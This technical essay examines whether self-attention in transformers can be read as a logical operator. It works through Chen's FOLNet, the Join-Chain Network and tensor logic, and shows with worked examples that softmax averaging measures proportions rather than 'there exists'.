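# Self-attention read as a logic operator, and what that explains about transformer reasoning

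## What self-attention computes, and what it would mean to call it logic

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, use self-attention to mix information between the words of a text. In *Learning Language Representations with Logical Inductive Bias*, Chen (2023) built a network out of operators modelled on logical deduction and observed that two of them "share similar forms" with self-attention. Chen wrote that this connection "probably explains" transformers' "strong reasoning performance".

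That wording comes from the abstract. Chen's introduction uses the weaker "might partially explain". Both versions use an observation about the shape of some formulas to explain why a kind of machine reasons well. To judge that step, readers need to know something about what a transformer calculates and what logicians mean by deduction.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. At first, a vector encodes little more than its token's identity and position. Each layer in a stack then updates the vectors, and the network makes its prediction from the final ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation, with vectors of 512 numbers and two stacks of six layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in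 2020, had 96 layers.

Each layer has two parts, and self-attention comes first. The network multiplies every token's vector by three matrices, whose entries it has learned in training, and so obtains three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much token x should take from token y, it computes the dot product of x's query and y's key, that is, it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It then divides by the square root of the vectors' length. The number that comes out is a score. A function called softmax turns all of x's scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The output for x is the average of all the value vectors under these weights. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V and with d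 for the length of a key, the formula is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dot products tend to be larger when vectors have more components, and dividing by the square root offsets this. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would otherwise push softmax into a region where it barely responds to small changes, and training would stall.

Suppose there are three tokens, Ann, Bob and Cat, and Ann's scores for them, after the division, are (0, 2, 0). Raising e to these powers gives 1, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 9.39, so Ann's attention weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11 (they add up to 1 before rounding). Suppose also that one entry of the value vectors stands for a feature that only Bob has, so its values for the three tokens are (0, 1, 0). Ann's output in that entry is then 0.11 × 0 + 0.79 × 1 + 0.11 × 0 = 0.79.

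If the score for Bob were 5 instead of 2, the output would be 0.99. If all three scores were equal, it would be 0.33, and if all three tokens had the feature, it would be 1 whatever the scores were. Cat gets a weight of 0.11 although Ann's score for Cat is zero, because softmax never returns exactly zero for a finite score. The example uses only 0s and 1s for simplicity, but in a real network the entries of a value vector can be any numbers, including negative ones, and have no labels.

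The example also assumes that the token "Ann" can attend to later tokens. It can in BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, which processes a whole passage at once. Models that write text from left to right apply a mask that sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In such a model, "Ann" could attend to "Bob" only if it came after "Bob" in the text.

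One layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight in each attention layer. A single head blends everything it gathers into one average, while eight heads can gather eight different things from different places. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that a head's work splits into two independent parts. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head draws from, and the value matrix and the output matrix that follows it determine what the head copies from them. In Ann's case, the 0.79 comes from the queries and keys, and the 1 it multiplies comes from the values. The logical reading gives the weights and the values different logical roles, so it depends on this split.

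The layer adds the head's output to Ann's vector rather than replacing it. Later layers do the same, so each token carries a running sum of its starting vector and everything added since. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but every layer takes its input from it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

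After attention, the feed-forward layer transforms each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. These steps can compute a logical "and". *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention* (Shin and Matzinger, 2025) gives a toy example in which "receive present" should lead to "happy" and "receive punishment" to "sad". Suppose attention has already added the vectors of the two words, so the sum has a 1 in the place for "receive" and a 1 in the place for "present". A unit that adds these two places and subtracts 1 outputs 1. If the text has "punishment" instead of "present", the same unit outputs 1 − 1 = 0, so it responds only when both "receive" and "present" are there.

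*The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, finds this layout strikingly similar in large language models from GPT-2 in 2019 to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, although newer models encode position differently and use more efficient variants of the heads. Mixing attention mechanisms within a model has recently become more common. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 27 model releases from 2026 and finds that 17 of them do this, for instance by alternating ordinary attention with layers that compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size. All eleven leading open-weight models that the paper compares still have some layers in which a token can draw on individual earlier tokens.

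### Facts, rules and chaining

Logic starts from statements that are true or false. A predicate is a property of one object (unary), as in Male(Omar), or a relation between two (binary), as in Father(Omar, Paul), which means that Omar is the father of Paul. Conjunction, written ∧, joins two statements with "and" and is true if both are. Disjunction, written ∨, joins them with "or" and is true if at least one is. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so ∃z Father(Omar, z) means that Omar is the father of somebody. If there are finitely many people to consider, "there exists" is shorthand for a long "or" (Omar is the father of Paul, or of Rita, or of the next person on the list). This equivalence first suggests a link between logic and a sum over tokens.

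A Horn clause is a rule whose conditions are joined by "and" and which has a single conclusion. Two such rules, adapted from an illustration of Chen's, are enough for a small deduction about a family:

- Father(x, y) → Parent(x, y): if x is the father of y, then x is a parent of y.
- Father(x, z) ∧ Parent(z, y) → Grandfather(x, y): if x is the father of z and z is a parent of y, then x is a grandfather of y.

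The person z appears only among the conditions of the grandfather rule, so the rule means that x is a grandfather of y if there is some z between them. "Every parent is a mother or a father" is not a Horn clause, because its conclusion contains an "or". This restriction is a large part of the appeal, because a simple procedure can find everything that follows from Horn clauses of this kind. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that reasoning with unrestricted statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

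Suppose Omar is the father of Paul, and Paul is the father of Rita. Each step of reasoning uses modus ponens, the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". In the first round, we fill in Omar and Paul in the rule that a father is a parent, which yields Parent(Omar, Paul). The same rule yields Parent(Paul, Rita). The grandfather rule cannot apply in this round because there are no facts about parents yet. In the second round, Omar is the father of Paul and Paul is a parent of Rita, so the rule yields that Omar is a grandfather of Rita. A third round adds nothing new, and the procedure stops. Applying rules to known facts in repeated rounds is called forward chaining, and the number of rounds a conclusion needs is a natural measure of how deep the reasoning goes.

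Chen applies this picture to text. The tokens are the objects. The starting facts are unary predicates, such as a token being a certain vocabulary word, and binary predicates, such as two tokens being three places apart. Facts the network computes later, such as that a token begins the answer to a question, count as deduced facts, and each layer corresponds to one round of chaining.

### Four claims in one sentence

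"Attention is a logic operator" can mean at least four things, and people who agree on one may well disagree on another.

The weakest claim, a notational one, is that the self-attention formula can be written as a logical operation. Algebra is enough to support it, provided someone specifies which part of the formula stands for which part of the logic, and under what conditions the two agree, exactly or approximately. *Join-Chain Network* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2022) does this most plainly, treating the attention weights as a binary predicate, the values as a unary predicate, multiplication as "and", and addition as "or". No experiment could refute such a translation, but a proof could show that it is loose or holds only for values between 0 and 1.

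Translating one operation into logic doesn't yet give a deduction, which needs many operations in a row and the right rule at each. Ann's output was 0.79, not 1. If every step of a five-step derivation passed on only 0.79 of the truth it received, about 0.3 would be left at the end, unless something in between rounded the number back up. The network also needs matrices that give the right attention weights for whatever rules the text contains. The capacity claim is that some setting of the network's weights makes a transformer carry out logical deduction. The evidence for it is a theorem or an explicit construction, which may use the whole network, including the feed-forward layers. Phan and Yamamoto (2024), in *Implementing Derivations of Definite Logic Programs with Self-Attention Networks*, argue that stacks of attention and feed-forward layers can implement derivations for a restricted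 class of formulas, both from the facts forward and from the goal backward. Zhang, Li and colleagues set the weights of BERT by hand so that its first layer sorts the input and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. They prove that n layers are enough for any problem in their test set that takes at most n − 2 steps, and the hand-set BERT solved every problem of up to ten steps.

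Phan and Yamamoto take their construction to show that large language models "implicitly have the power of logical inference". That may be fair as a statement about what some choice of weights would do. But a language model's weights come from training, not from choices made by hand, and training rewards right answers however the network arrives at them. The mechanism claim is that trained transformers do carry out deduction in their attention layers.

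The second half of the same BERT study is the clearest demonstration I know of that this is a separate matter.

 

The researchers trained an ordinary BERT on hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no puzzles of the form "Alice is smart; if smart and cautious, then sad; is Alice sad?", which the hand-set version solves without error. They generated one set by drawing facts and rules at random and working out the answers, and a second set by fixing the answers first and drawing rules to match. A model trained on the first set got 95.5% of that set's six-step puzzles right, but only 57.3% of the six-step puzzles in the second. A model trained on the second set scored 99.9% on its own two-step puzzles and 53.0% on those in the first. The rules of inference are identical in both sets, so a network that had learned to apply them should have scored about equally well on each.

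According to the researchers' analysis, BERT had learned a collection of statistical cues, one of which is the number of rules in a puzzle. Adding a rule can make a new conclusion provable but can never make an old one unprovable, so "yes" is more likely in puzzles with more rules, and a network can improve its guesses by counting rules without applying any. The result shows that training can miss a perfect solution that the network is able to represent, even when test scores look excellent. It covers only one small model on one family of puzzles, so it does not show that larger transformers fail in the same way.

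Even if a network does deduce, it might not do so in its attention layers. On the usual view, as Shin and Matzinger describe it, attention only brings the relevant pieces together and the feed-forward layer does the logic, as in the example with "receive" and "present". For a different task, naming the grammatical categories of two neighbouring words, Shin and Matzinger worked out two solutions by hand. One divides the work in this way, and in the other the match between queries and keys itself identifies the pair. Both give the same answers, so researchers cannot tell from the answers which one a network uses. Evidence for the mechanism claim therefore has to come from inside trained networks, preferably from interventions such as activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another to find which parts cause an output.

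Chen's sentence makes the strongest of the four claims, the explanatory claim that transformers reason well because attention has a logical character. Zhang, Chen and Chen go straight from their translation to a similar conclusion, offering it as "a novel explanation why the multi-head attention achieves great success" in language processing. But even if someone found attention heads carrying out modus ponens in a large model, those heads might matter for a few textbook puzzles and hardly at all for the mathematics and programming the model is known for. Its success there might come from its size, its training data, or its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before its answer. Any mechanism for moving information between tokens might also have served as well, in which case the resemblance to logic would not explain the model's success.

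Showing that attention's logical character explains transformer reasoning would require comparing reasoning with and without that character while keeping everything else the same. The popularity of attention among the best models doesn't provide this comparison. Tan and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from their survey because a model's scores also depend on its scale, its training, the computation it is allowed for reasoning and the system that runs it. Stronger evidence would come from comparing networks that match in size, data and training and differ only in how closely their layers follow the logical pattern. Another test would be to disable the heads that perform deductions in a capable model and check whether its reasoning suffers more than its other abilities.

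## Reading the weighted sum as "there exists"

The translation in the Join-Chain paper starts from an operation that Zhang and colleagues call a join and write as

P(x) = ∃y W(x, y) ∧ P(y)

W is a binary predicate, here "y is a parent of x". The P on the right is the original property (being a doctor), and the P on the left is the new one (having a doctor for a parent). The right-hand side can be written as a long "or" with one term, W(x, y) ∧ P(y), for each token y. If we replace W with the attention weights, P with the values, "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition, we get the weighted sum that a head computes.

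Multiplication matches "and" exactly for 0s and 1s, since the product is 1 only if both numbers are. Addition only approximates "or". If both of Ann's parents are doctors, the sum is 2, while "true or true" is just true. The paper's abstract deals with this by using probabilities and describing attention as the "union bound" of the join. The union bound is the rule that the chance of at least one of several things being true is at most the sum of their separate chances. If the chance that Bob is a doctor and Ann's parent is 0.5, and the same goes for Cat, the sum is 1. The chance that at least one of them qualifies is between 0.5 and 1 (0.75 if the two are independent). So the sum is never too low, and it is exact when no two terms can be true together. The part of the paper that explains the translation doesn't derive this bound or check whether it suits weights that come from softmax.

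### From one join to a tree

A single join is a very small piece of reasoning. The paper's main example has five variables. With example meanings filled in, x is a nurse who has a friend who is a baker and a parent who is a teacher, and that parent has a neighbour who is a doctor and a boss who is a lawyer. This can be drawn as a tree with the nurse at the root, connected to the friend and the parent, and the parent connected to the neighbour and the boss.

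The network works from the leaves towards the root. In the first layer, three heads check in parallel whether each token has a doctor for a neighbour, a lawyer for a boss, or a baker for a friend. The "and" that follows combines the first two of these with "is a teacher" into one new property. In the second layer, a single head checks whether x has a parent with that property, and a final "and" combines the result with x having a baker for a friend and being a nurse. Some facts, such as who is a nurse, aren't used until a later layer. The network therefore needs skip connections, the links behind the residual stream, to carry these facts forward, and Zhang and colleagues offer this as a new interpretation of why transformers have them.

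They prove more generally that a join-chain network with L layers and H heads can express every formula of this type whose tree has height at most L and at most H leaves. The nurse formula's tree has height two and three leaves, so two layers of three heads are enough. If a formula joins several trees with "or", the number of layers is the height of the tallest tree, and the number of heads is the total number of leaves across all the trees. An example in the proof has eight variables in a tree of height three, and it needs four heads in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third.

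Many formulas fall outside this class. "Ann has two friends who are also friends with each other" is excluded because it forms a triangle, not a tree. The class also has no "for all". A join always produces a property of one token, so it can derive that Omar is a grandfather of somebody, but not that he is a grandfather of Rita, as the rule from the first section does. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, built a layer for questions about pairs. It keeps a vector for every pair of items instead of every item, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items. Mohsenvand uses "join" only for questions about pairs and calls a search over single items a lookup. In these terms, the join of Zhang and colleagues is a lookup once P is known for every token.

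The theorem also assumes that every binary predicate is a function of unary predicates in the network's input. A head computes its score for a pair only from x's vector and y's vector, so any relation it tests must be recoverable from those two vectors. A head can test "three places apart" because each token's vector encodes its position. It can't test "Bob is a parent of Ann" if the text states this but neither name's vector contains it yet. An earlier layer would first have to write something like "parent: Bob" into Ann's vector, and a later query could then match it.

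The larger gap is that the proof assumes each head learns the join it needs at every layer. The theorem therefore gives the number and order of joins that a tree-shaped formula needs, while the step from joins to softmax attention depends entirely on the translation of "and" and "or".

Zhang and colleagues suggest, based on this count, that transformers might manage with fewer heads in their later layers, because fewer joins remain as the calculation moves up the tree. They ran no experiments to test this. They also treat the network as evaluating one formula from the bottom up, whereas a language model computes something for every token in the text and could well start on new formulas in its late layers.

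### The same sum in tensor logic

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, proposed a programming language for AI in which every statement is an equation between tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a list and a table are both tensors. The proposal starts from Datalog, a simple logic programming language whose rules are Horn clauses. A relation between people becomes a table of 0s and 1s, with a 1 wherever the relation holds. The rule

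Aunt(x, z) ← Sister(x, y), Parent(y, z)

then becomes

A(x, z) = H( Σ S(x, y) · P(y, z) )

where the sum runs over all y. This is the weighted sum of the Join-Chain paper with one addition, the step function H, which returns 1 for any positive number and 0 otherwise. Domingos includes it because more than one y may satisfy the conditions, and the sum would then exceed 1. With the step in place, one doctor parent gives H(1) = 1 and two give H(2) = 1, so "or" comes out right every time.

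Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, ran this recipe on 1,972 people from the Bible and the 1,727 parent links between them. They multiplied the table of known ancestors by the table of parents, added the result to the known ancestors, applied the step function and repeated. Without the step function, the entry for a grandparent would grow by at least one every round. The calculation settled after 74 rounds with 33,945 ancestor links. These included all the parent links, one more multiplication added nothing, and nobody was their own ancestor. The experiment confirms what the algebra already implied, that Boolean tables with a step function can carry out forward chaining exactly, to a depth of dozens of inference steps. It doesn't involve attention, which Shah and Zadrozny leave for future work.

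Domingos does write out attention in the same language. Slightly simplified, the two central equations are

Comp[p, p′] = softmax( Query[p, k] Key[p′, k] / √D )

Attn[p, v] = Comp[p, p′] Val[p′, v]

Here p is the position that receives information, p′ is a position the information comes from, k and v index the entries of the vectors, and D is the length of a key. We sum over any index that appears only on the right.

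The equation for Comp has the form of a Datalog rule, a sum of products inside a function, but the function is softmax instead of a step function. If the queries and keys held only 0s and 1s, a step function would turn the equation into "p matches p′ if there is some feature that is 1 in both p's query and p′'s key". Ann would match each of her parents with a value of 1, whereas softmax splits a total of 1 between them. The equation for Attn is just the join, with no function applied to the sum.

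Tensor logic puts attention and deduction in one notation, which makes it easy to see where they differ. Domingos doesn't conclude that language models deduce. In the proposed language, each equation can end in a smooth version of the step function whose sharpness depends on a temperature, and at temperature zero the reasoning becomes purely deductive. Domingos contrasts this with large language models, which "may hallucinate even at T=0". The temperature that users can set in a language model is different because it controls how the model picks its next word, and lowering it doesn't sharpen the softmax inside the attention heads.

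### One doctor parent or two

Ann's case shows how much the missing step matters. The text now includes both of her parents, Bob and Cat. Her scores are 0 for herself and 2 for each parent, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.06 for herself and 0.47 for each parent. The values are 1 for doctors and 0 for everyone else.

| Who is a doctor | "Some parent of Ann is a doctor" | Datalog rule with step | Attention output |
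|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | false | 0 | 0 |
| Ann only | false | 0 | 0.06 |
| Bob only | true | 1 | 0.47 |
| Bob and Cat | true | 1 | 0.94 |

"There exists" has the same truth value in the last two rows, but the attention output is twice as large in one as in the other. The head computes something close to the proportion of Ann's parents who are doctors.

This also undermines the union bound. An upper bound on the probability of something certainly true must be at least 1, but the output is 0.47. The bound would hold if W(Ann, Bob) and W(Ann, Cat) were really 0.47 each, but Bob and Cat are both fully Ann's parents, and softmax can't give both a weight of 1. The output is exactly the probability that a token picked at random according to Ann's attention weights is a doctor. This agrees with "there exists" only when there is a single candidate and the head puts nearly all its weight on it.

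People who write programs in the style of transformers have long treated attention as an average. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language that splits attention into two operations. "Select" marks which positions match, as true or false, and "aggregate" combines their values. One example program computes the fraction of letters in a text that are "a". In *Tracr* (2023), which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, a position that selects the values 10 and 20 receives 15. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives the formula for this average, which divides each row of the true-or-false table of matches by its sum. Ann's row (0, 1, 1) becomes (0, ½, ½). The undivided table is a binary predicate, but dividing it changes the result from whether some of the matched positions have a property to what share of them do.

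This point has a formal version for graph neural networks, in which each node in a graph updates its vector using those of its neighbours. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) compares three ways of combining the neighbours on graphs of a fixed size. Taking the maximum matches a logic built on "some neighbour has P", taking the sum matches one built on "at least n neighbours have P", and taking the mean matches one built on "at least this fraction of the neighbours have P". These networks weight all neighbours equally, so they correspond to an attention head whose matching tokens all have the same score. On graphs of a fixed size, the logic of fractions can express everything the logic of "some" can and more, because with at most 50 neighbours "some" just means "at least one fiftieth". An average therefore keeps the information that a witness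 exists (a y that makes the statement true), but something else has to decode it.

### Sharper attention

One reply to the averaging objection is that trained heads can have much larger scores than Ann's, and that softmax then nearly selects the highest-scoring people. If her scores are (0, 10, 10), her own weight falls from 0.06 to about 0.00002. This fixes the second row of the table, where Ann's own profession affected the answer. The third row only changes from 0.47 to 0.50, because two tied parents split the weight however large their scores are. Breaking the tie, say in favour of whoever comes later in the text, makes the result worse, because the output is 0 if Cat gets all the weight and only Bob is a doctor.

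Letting the profession influence the scores does work. Suppose being a parent adds 10 to the score and being a doctor adds 5. If only Bob is a doctor, the scores are (0, 15, 10) and the output is 0.99. If both parents are doctors, the output is 1.00; if neither is, it is 0; and if only Ann is a doctor, it is 0.003. The head now attends almost entirely to witnesses (parents who are doctors) if there are any, and the output indicates whether there are. (People whose parents aren't in the text need a dummy token to attend to, because otherwise any doctor would count as a witness.) *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar arrangement in a proof. A special case of it tests whether any token so far has some property. Tokens with the property get higher scores, a small bonus for later positions breaks ties, and the value at the highest-scoring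 token indicates whether that token has the property. The result is within 0.2 of the right answer, which is 0 or 1.

So a softmax head can compute "there exists" almost exactly. But the weights in this solution depend on both the parent relation and the profession, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' translation they stand for W alone. Someone who looked only for heads whose weights match a relation and whose values match a property would miss this solution.

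Text length also limits how sharp attention can be. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the scores stay within a fixed range, every attention weight shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. At the usual temperature of 1, no attention weight can exceed e raised to the gap between the highest and lowest score, divided by the number of tokens. They measured these gaps in Gemma 2B and 7B, two language models from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of code. In the 2B model the average gap was 5.69, which limits any one token to about 0.07 of the weight. The largest gap was 14.78, which imposes no limit at that length. So some heads in real models can be sharp on long texts, but a typical head can't put most of its weight on one token.

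Mohsenvand measured this effect on accuracy using the card game SET. Three cards form a set if every attribute, such as colour or shape, is the same on all three or different on all three. Six small networks were trained on tables of eight cards to tell whether any two of them complete a set with a card in hand, which is a "there exists" over pairs of cards. On tables of 364 cards they were right 72.0% of the time, and three of the six did no better than chance, because the combined weight of tens of thousands of wrong pairs outweighed the one correct pair. When Mohsenvand multiplied the scores by 2, 4 and 8 without retraining, accuracy rose to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. At temperature zero, where only the best-scoring pairs count, it was 99.8%, which suggests that the networks had learned the right test for a witness and that the soft average caused nearly all the errors.

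Setting the temperature to zero won't fix every network. On another task, networks trained to find the highest-priority item among at most 16 picked correctly from only 36.3% of sets of 4,096, even at temperature zero. Their scores contained errors of a few thousandths, which were too small to matter among 16 items but large enough to change which item scored highest among thousands. Veličković and colleagues also warn that switching a trained transformer to temperature zero can make it less accurate.

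### A threshold after the average

The other reply is that the feed-forward half of the layer, which follows attention, can turn a proportion back into a yes or no. Yang and colleagues give a version of the step function that a feed-forward layer can compute exactly. It returns 0 below ¼ and 1 above ¾, and rises in a straight line between them. On Ann's outputs it maps 0.06 to 0 and 0.94 to 1, but it maps 0.47 to 0.44, which is still neither a yes nor a no. A function that rises between 0.1 and 0.4 gets all four rows of the table right.

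But the right threshold depends on how many candidates there are. Suppose a head with the same scores matches teachers to their pupils. For a teacher with 50 pupils, one of them a doctor, the output is 0.02, and the statement "some pupil is a doctor" is true. For a teacher who is a doctor and has two pupils who aren't, the output is 0.06, and the statement is false. The false case has the higher output, so no threshold can classify both correctly.

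Schönherr and Lutz show what averaging can express when there is no limit on the number of neighbours. Their networks give non-neighbours a weight of exactly zero, so any positive average means that a witness exists. If the functions between the averages are continuous (without sudden jumps), the network can let "true" mean "anything above zero" and still handle "some neighbour has some neighbour with P". It can't handle formulas that mix "some" and "all", such as "some neighbour has only neighbours with P", because it can't raise arbitrarily small positive numbers to 1. Using a step function or limiting the number of neighbours removes this restriction. The tree-shaped formulas of Zhang and colleagues contain only "some", so the restriction doesn't affect them. Softmax is still a problem for them because it gives every token a little weight, so "anything above zero" is true of Ann even when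 she is the only doctor.

In practice, computers round extremely small numbers to exactly zero. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) uses this rounding to make soft attention test whether at least k items have a property.

Yang and colleagues have a more general solution. Attention averages rather than counts, so their construction turns the average back into a count. Suppose the current token is number 50 and exactly one token so far has the property. One head weights all 50 tokens equally and returns 1/50. A second head uses this fraction to set its scores, which peak at the token whose number is the count plus one, here token 2. Its values are the position numbers, so it returns roughly 2. The feed-forward layer subtracts 1 and rounds, which gives a count of 1. If no token had the property, the second head's scores would peak at token 1 and the count would be 0.

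The second head needs scores that get sharper as the text gets longer, or position numbers that grow without limit. Some device of this kind is necessary because of an earlier result by Hahn, which Yang and colleagues cite. If a transformer has fixed weights, ordinary soft attention, bounded position vectors and no operation that magnifies small differences without limit, changing one token in a text of n tokens changes any output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Making one person among thousands a doctor is such a change. In real transformers, one possible way around this limit is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector and in its original form can magnify small differences.

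With these additions, "there exists" takes one or two attention heads and a feed-forward layer. The heads collect the evidence, and the nonlinear functions after them serve as Domingos's step function. On this reading, the whole transformer layer acts as a logic operator, if anything does, because the weighted sum alone measures a proportion.

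## Reading a layer as a step of modus ponens

The Join-Chain translation starts from the formula for attention and describes its parts in logical terms. In 2023, Chen started instead from an inference rule with uncertain premises and worked out that, to apply it, a network would have to compute a matrix multiplication followed by a simple function. This computation became the basis of FOLNet (First-Order Logic Network), in which Chen found the resemblance to self-attention. FOLNet outscored comparable transformers on several language benchmarks.

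### From a rule to a matrix

In the Join-Chain reading, truth values lie between 0 and 1, but the entries of a transformer's value vectors can be any real number. Chen avoids this mismatch by treating each entry as a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that some statement is true. A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, 2 means 0.88, and −2 means 0.12. Negating a statement flips the sign of its logit.

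In each rule, a conclusion Q holds if certain premises are true and certain others are false. One of Chen's examples is that x is edible if x is a mushroom and x is not toxic. Strict Horn clauses have no negated premises, so this form is slightly more general. To apply such a rule, the network has to compute how likely all the conditions are to hold together, and then what that implies about Q.

Take two premises with logits a and b. If they are independent, the probability that both are true is the product of their probabilities:

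1/(1 + e^(−a)) × 1/(1 + e^(−b)) = 1/(1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−(a+b)))

Chen drops the cross-terms, which are the two middle terms of the denominator. This leaves the probability whose logit is a + b, so "and" becomes addition. Because both dropped terms are positive, the result overestimates the true probability. It is exact if the rule has a single premise.

The network also has to learn which premises belong in which rule. Training changes weights in small steps, but a premise is either in a rule or not. Chen therefore treats the rule itself as random. Each premise has some chance of appearing as it stands, some chance of appearing negated, and some chance of being absent. The probability that the conditions hold is then an average over all these possible rules. Chen approximates it by averaging the logits first and converting the result into a probability afterwards, which gives

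z = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ is the logit of the first premise, and k₁ is the chance that this premise appears as it stands minus the chance that it appears negated, so every k lies between −1 and 1. With many rules, each rule's k's form one row of a matrix K, which Chen calls the kernel, and the whole calculation is z = Kv.

Averaging the logits before converting them to probabilities causes an error when the rule is uncertain. Suppose the rule has one premise, which is equally likely to be a statement with logit 4 or one with logit −2. The correct average of the two probabilities is 0.55. Averaging the logits gives 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Chen notes that the approximation improves as the rule becomes more certain.

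The remaining step is modus ponens proper. An "if … then" statement is false only if its condition is true and its conclusion is false. Chen assumes that, before taking the rule into account, the conclusion has even odds. Given the rule, Q is certain if the conditions hold and stays at even odds if they don't, so its probability is one half plus half the probability of the conditions. In logits, this is

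u = ln(1 + 2e^z)

This function is always positive, so a rule can push the probability of its conclusion above one half but never below. Chen shows that the function stays close to a shifted ReLU, the step in a feed-forward layer that sets negative numbers to zero.

The derivation makes two more independence assumptions, and neither fits attention well. The first is that the choice of premises doesn't depend on whether they are true. But in a transformer, the same token vectors supply both the scores and the values, and the head that tested almost exactly for a doctor among Ann's parents worked only because being a doctor raised a token's score. The second is that learning that a rule holds doesn't change the probability of its premises. Under Chen's even-odds assumption, it should lower that probability, since a rule can fail only when its premises are true. For example, Bayes' rule would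 reduce a probability of 0.78 to 0.63.

### Two uncertain premises

Dropping the cross-terms causes the largest errors. Suppose the premises are "Bob is a doctor" and "Cat is a doctor", and the conclusion is that both of Ann's parents are doctors. For independent premises, the table compares the exact probabilities of "and" and "or" with Chen's sum (both k's equal to 1) and with an attention head that gives each parent a weight of one half.

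| Logits for Bob and Cat | Exact "and" | Exact "or" | Summed logits | Attention, half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 and −2 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

In the middle row, Cat is probably not a doctor, so it is very unlikely that both parents are, yet the sum gives even odds. The exact denominator is 1 + 0.14 + 7.39 + 1 = 9.52, but the approximation drops the 0.14 and the 7.39. The 7.39 comes from the doubtful premise and should make the conjunction fail.

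The error grows if the other premise is very certain. With logits of 4 and −2, the exact probability is 0.12, but the sum gives 0.88. A conjunction can never be more likely than its least likely premise, but in a sum, strong support for Bob makes up for the doubt about Cat.

Longer rules fail in a different way. If ten independent premises each have a probability of 0.88, the probability that all ten are true is 0.28. Adding their logits gives 20, which corresponds to a probability of almost 1, while attention with equal weights gives 0.88 however many premises there are.

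Lowe, Earle and colleagues derived the exact logit versions of "and" and "or" in *Logical Activation Functions* (2021), then looked for approximations that take less computation. They found that adding logits approximates "and" well only if both premises are unlikely, and "or" only if both are likely. In all other cases they use the smaller logit for "and" and the larger one for "or". For the three rows of the table, their version of "and" gives 0.88, 0.12 and 0.02, which is much closer to the exact value than the sum is in the first two rows. But it requires comparing the premises with each other, which a weighted sum of values can't do.

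They also point out that adding logits is exactly the right way to combine independent pieces of evidence for the same statement, by Bayes' rule. Suppose we start from even odds that Bob is a doctor, and two independent witnesses would each, on their own, raise the probability to 0.88. Together they raise it to 0.98. If one witness supports the statement and an equally reliable one contradicts it, the probability is back at 0.50. These are the same numbers that are wrong for a conjunction of two statements.

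The second half of Chen's rule makes the errors look smaller because it squeezes all probabilities into the range from 0.5 to 1. For the first two rows, the conclusion should have probabilities of 0.89 and 0.55, but the full rule gives 0.99 and 0.75.

### The seven operators of FOLNet

A complete version of this inference would let every property and relation in the text depend on every other. To deduce relations between pairs of tokens from relations between other pairs, the kernel would need an entry for every combination of four tokens. FOLNet was trained on 128-token passages, each with about 268 million such combinations. Its larger setting has 64 relations per pair, which would bring the kernel to about 1.1 trillion entries.

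Chen therefore allows only kernels that involve one or two tokens, and lets each operator sum over only one dimension, either the tokens or the features (the entries of a vector). These limits leave seven operators. Each multiplies a kernel, which represents rules, by premises.

| Operator | Combines | Deduces | Sums over | Example, after Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bool | properties of x | property of x | features | x is a mushroom and not toxic, so x is edible |
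| assoc | property of x, property of y | relation of x to y | features | x is San Francisco and y is Los Angeles, so they are in the same state |
| join | relation of x to a, property of a | property of x | tokens | x was born in a, and a is the USA, so x is a US citizen |
| cjoin | property of a, relation of x to a | property of x | tokens | like join, with rule and premise swapped |
| mu | two relations of x to a | property of x | tokens | x applied for a job at a and got an offer from a, so x has a job |
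| prod | property of x, relation of x to y | relation of x to y | features | x graduated and x studied at y, so x graduated from y |
| trans | relation of x to a, relation of a to y | relation of x to y | tokens | x is the father of a, and a is a parent of y, so x is the grandfather of y |

Self-attention corresponds to assoc followed by join. The assoc operator computes the attention scores as dot products of queries and keys. Softmax turns these scores into weights, which the join operator uses as its kernel, with the value vectors as its premises. The network therefore recomputes its rules for every text. Chen justifies this by noting that a rule is itself a statement that can be true or false, since "if B then A" means "A or not B".

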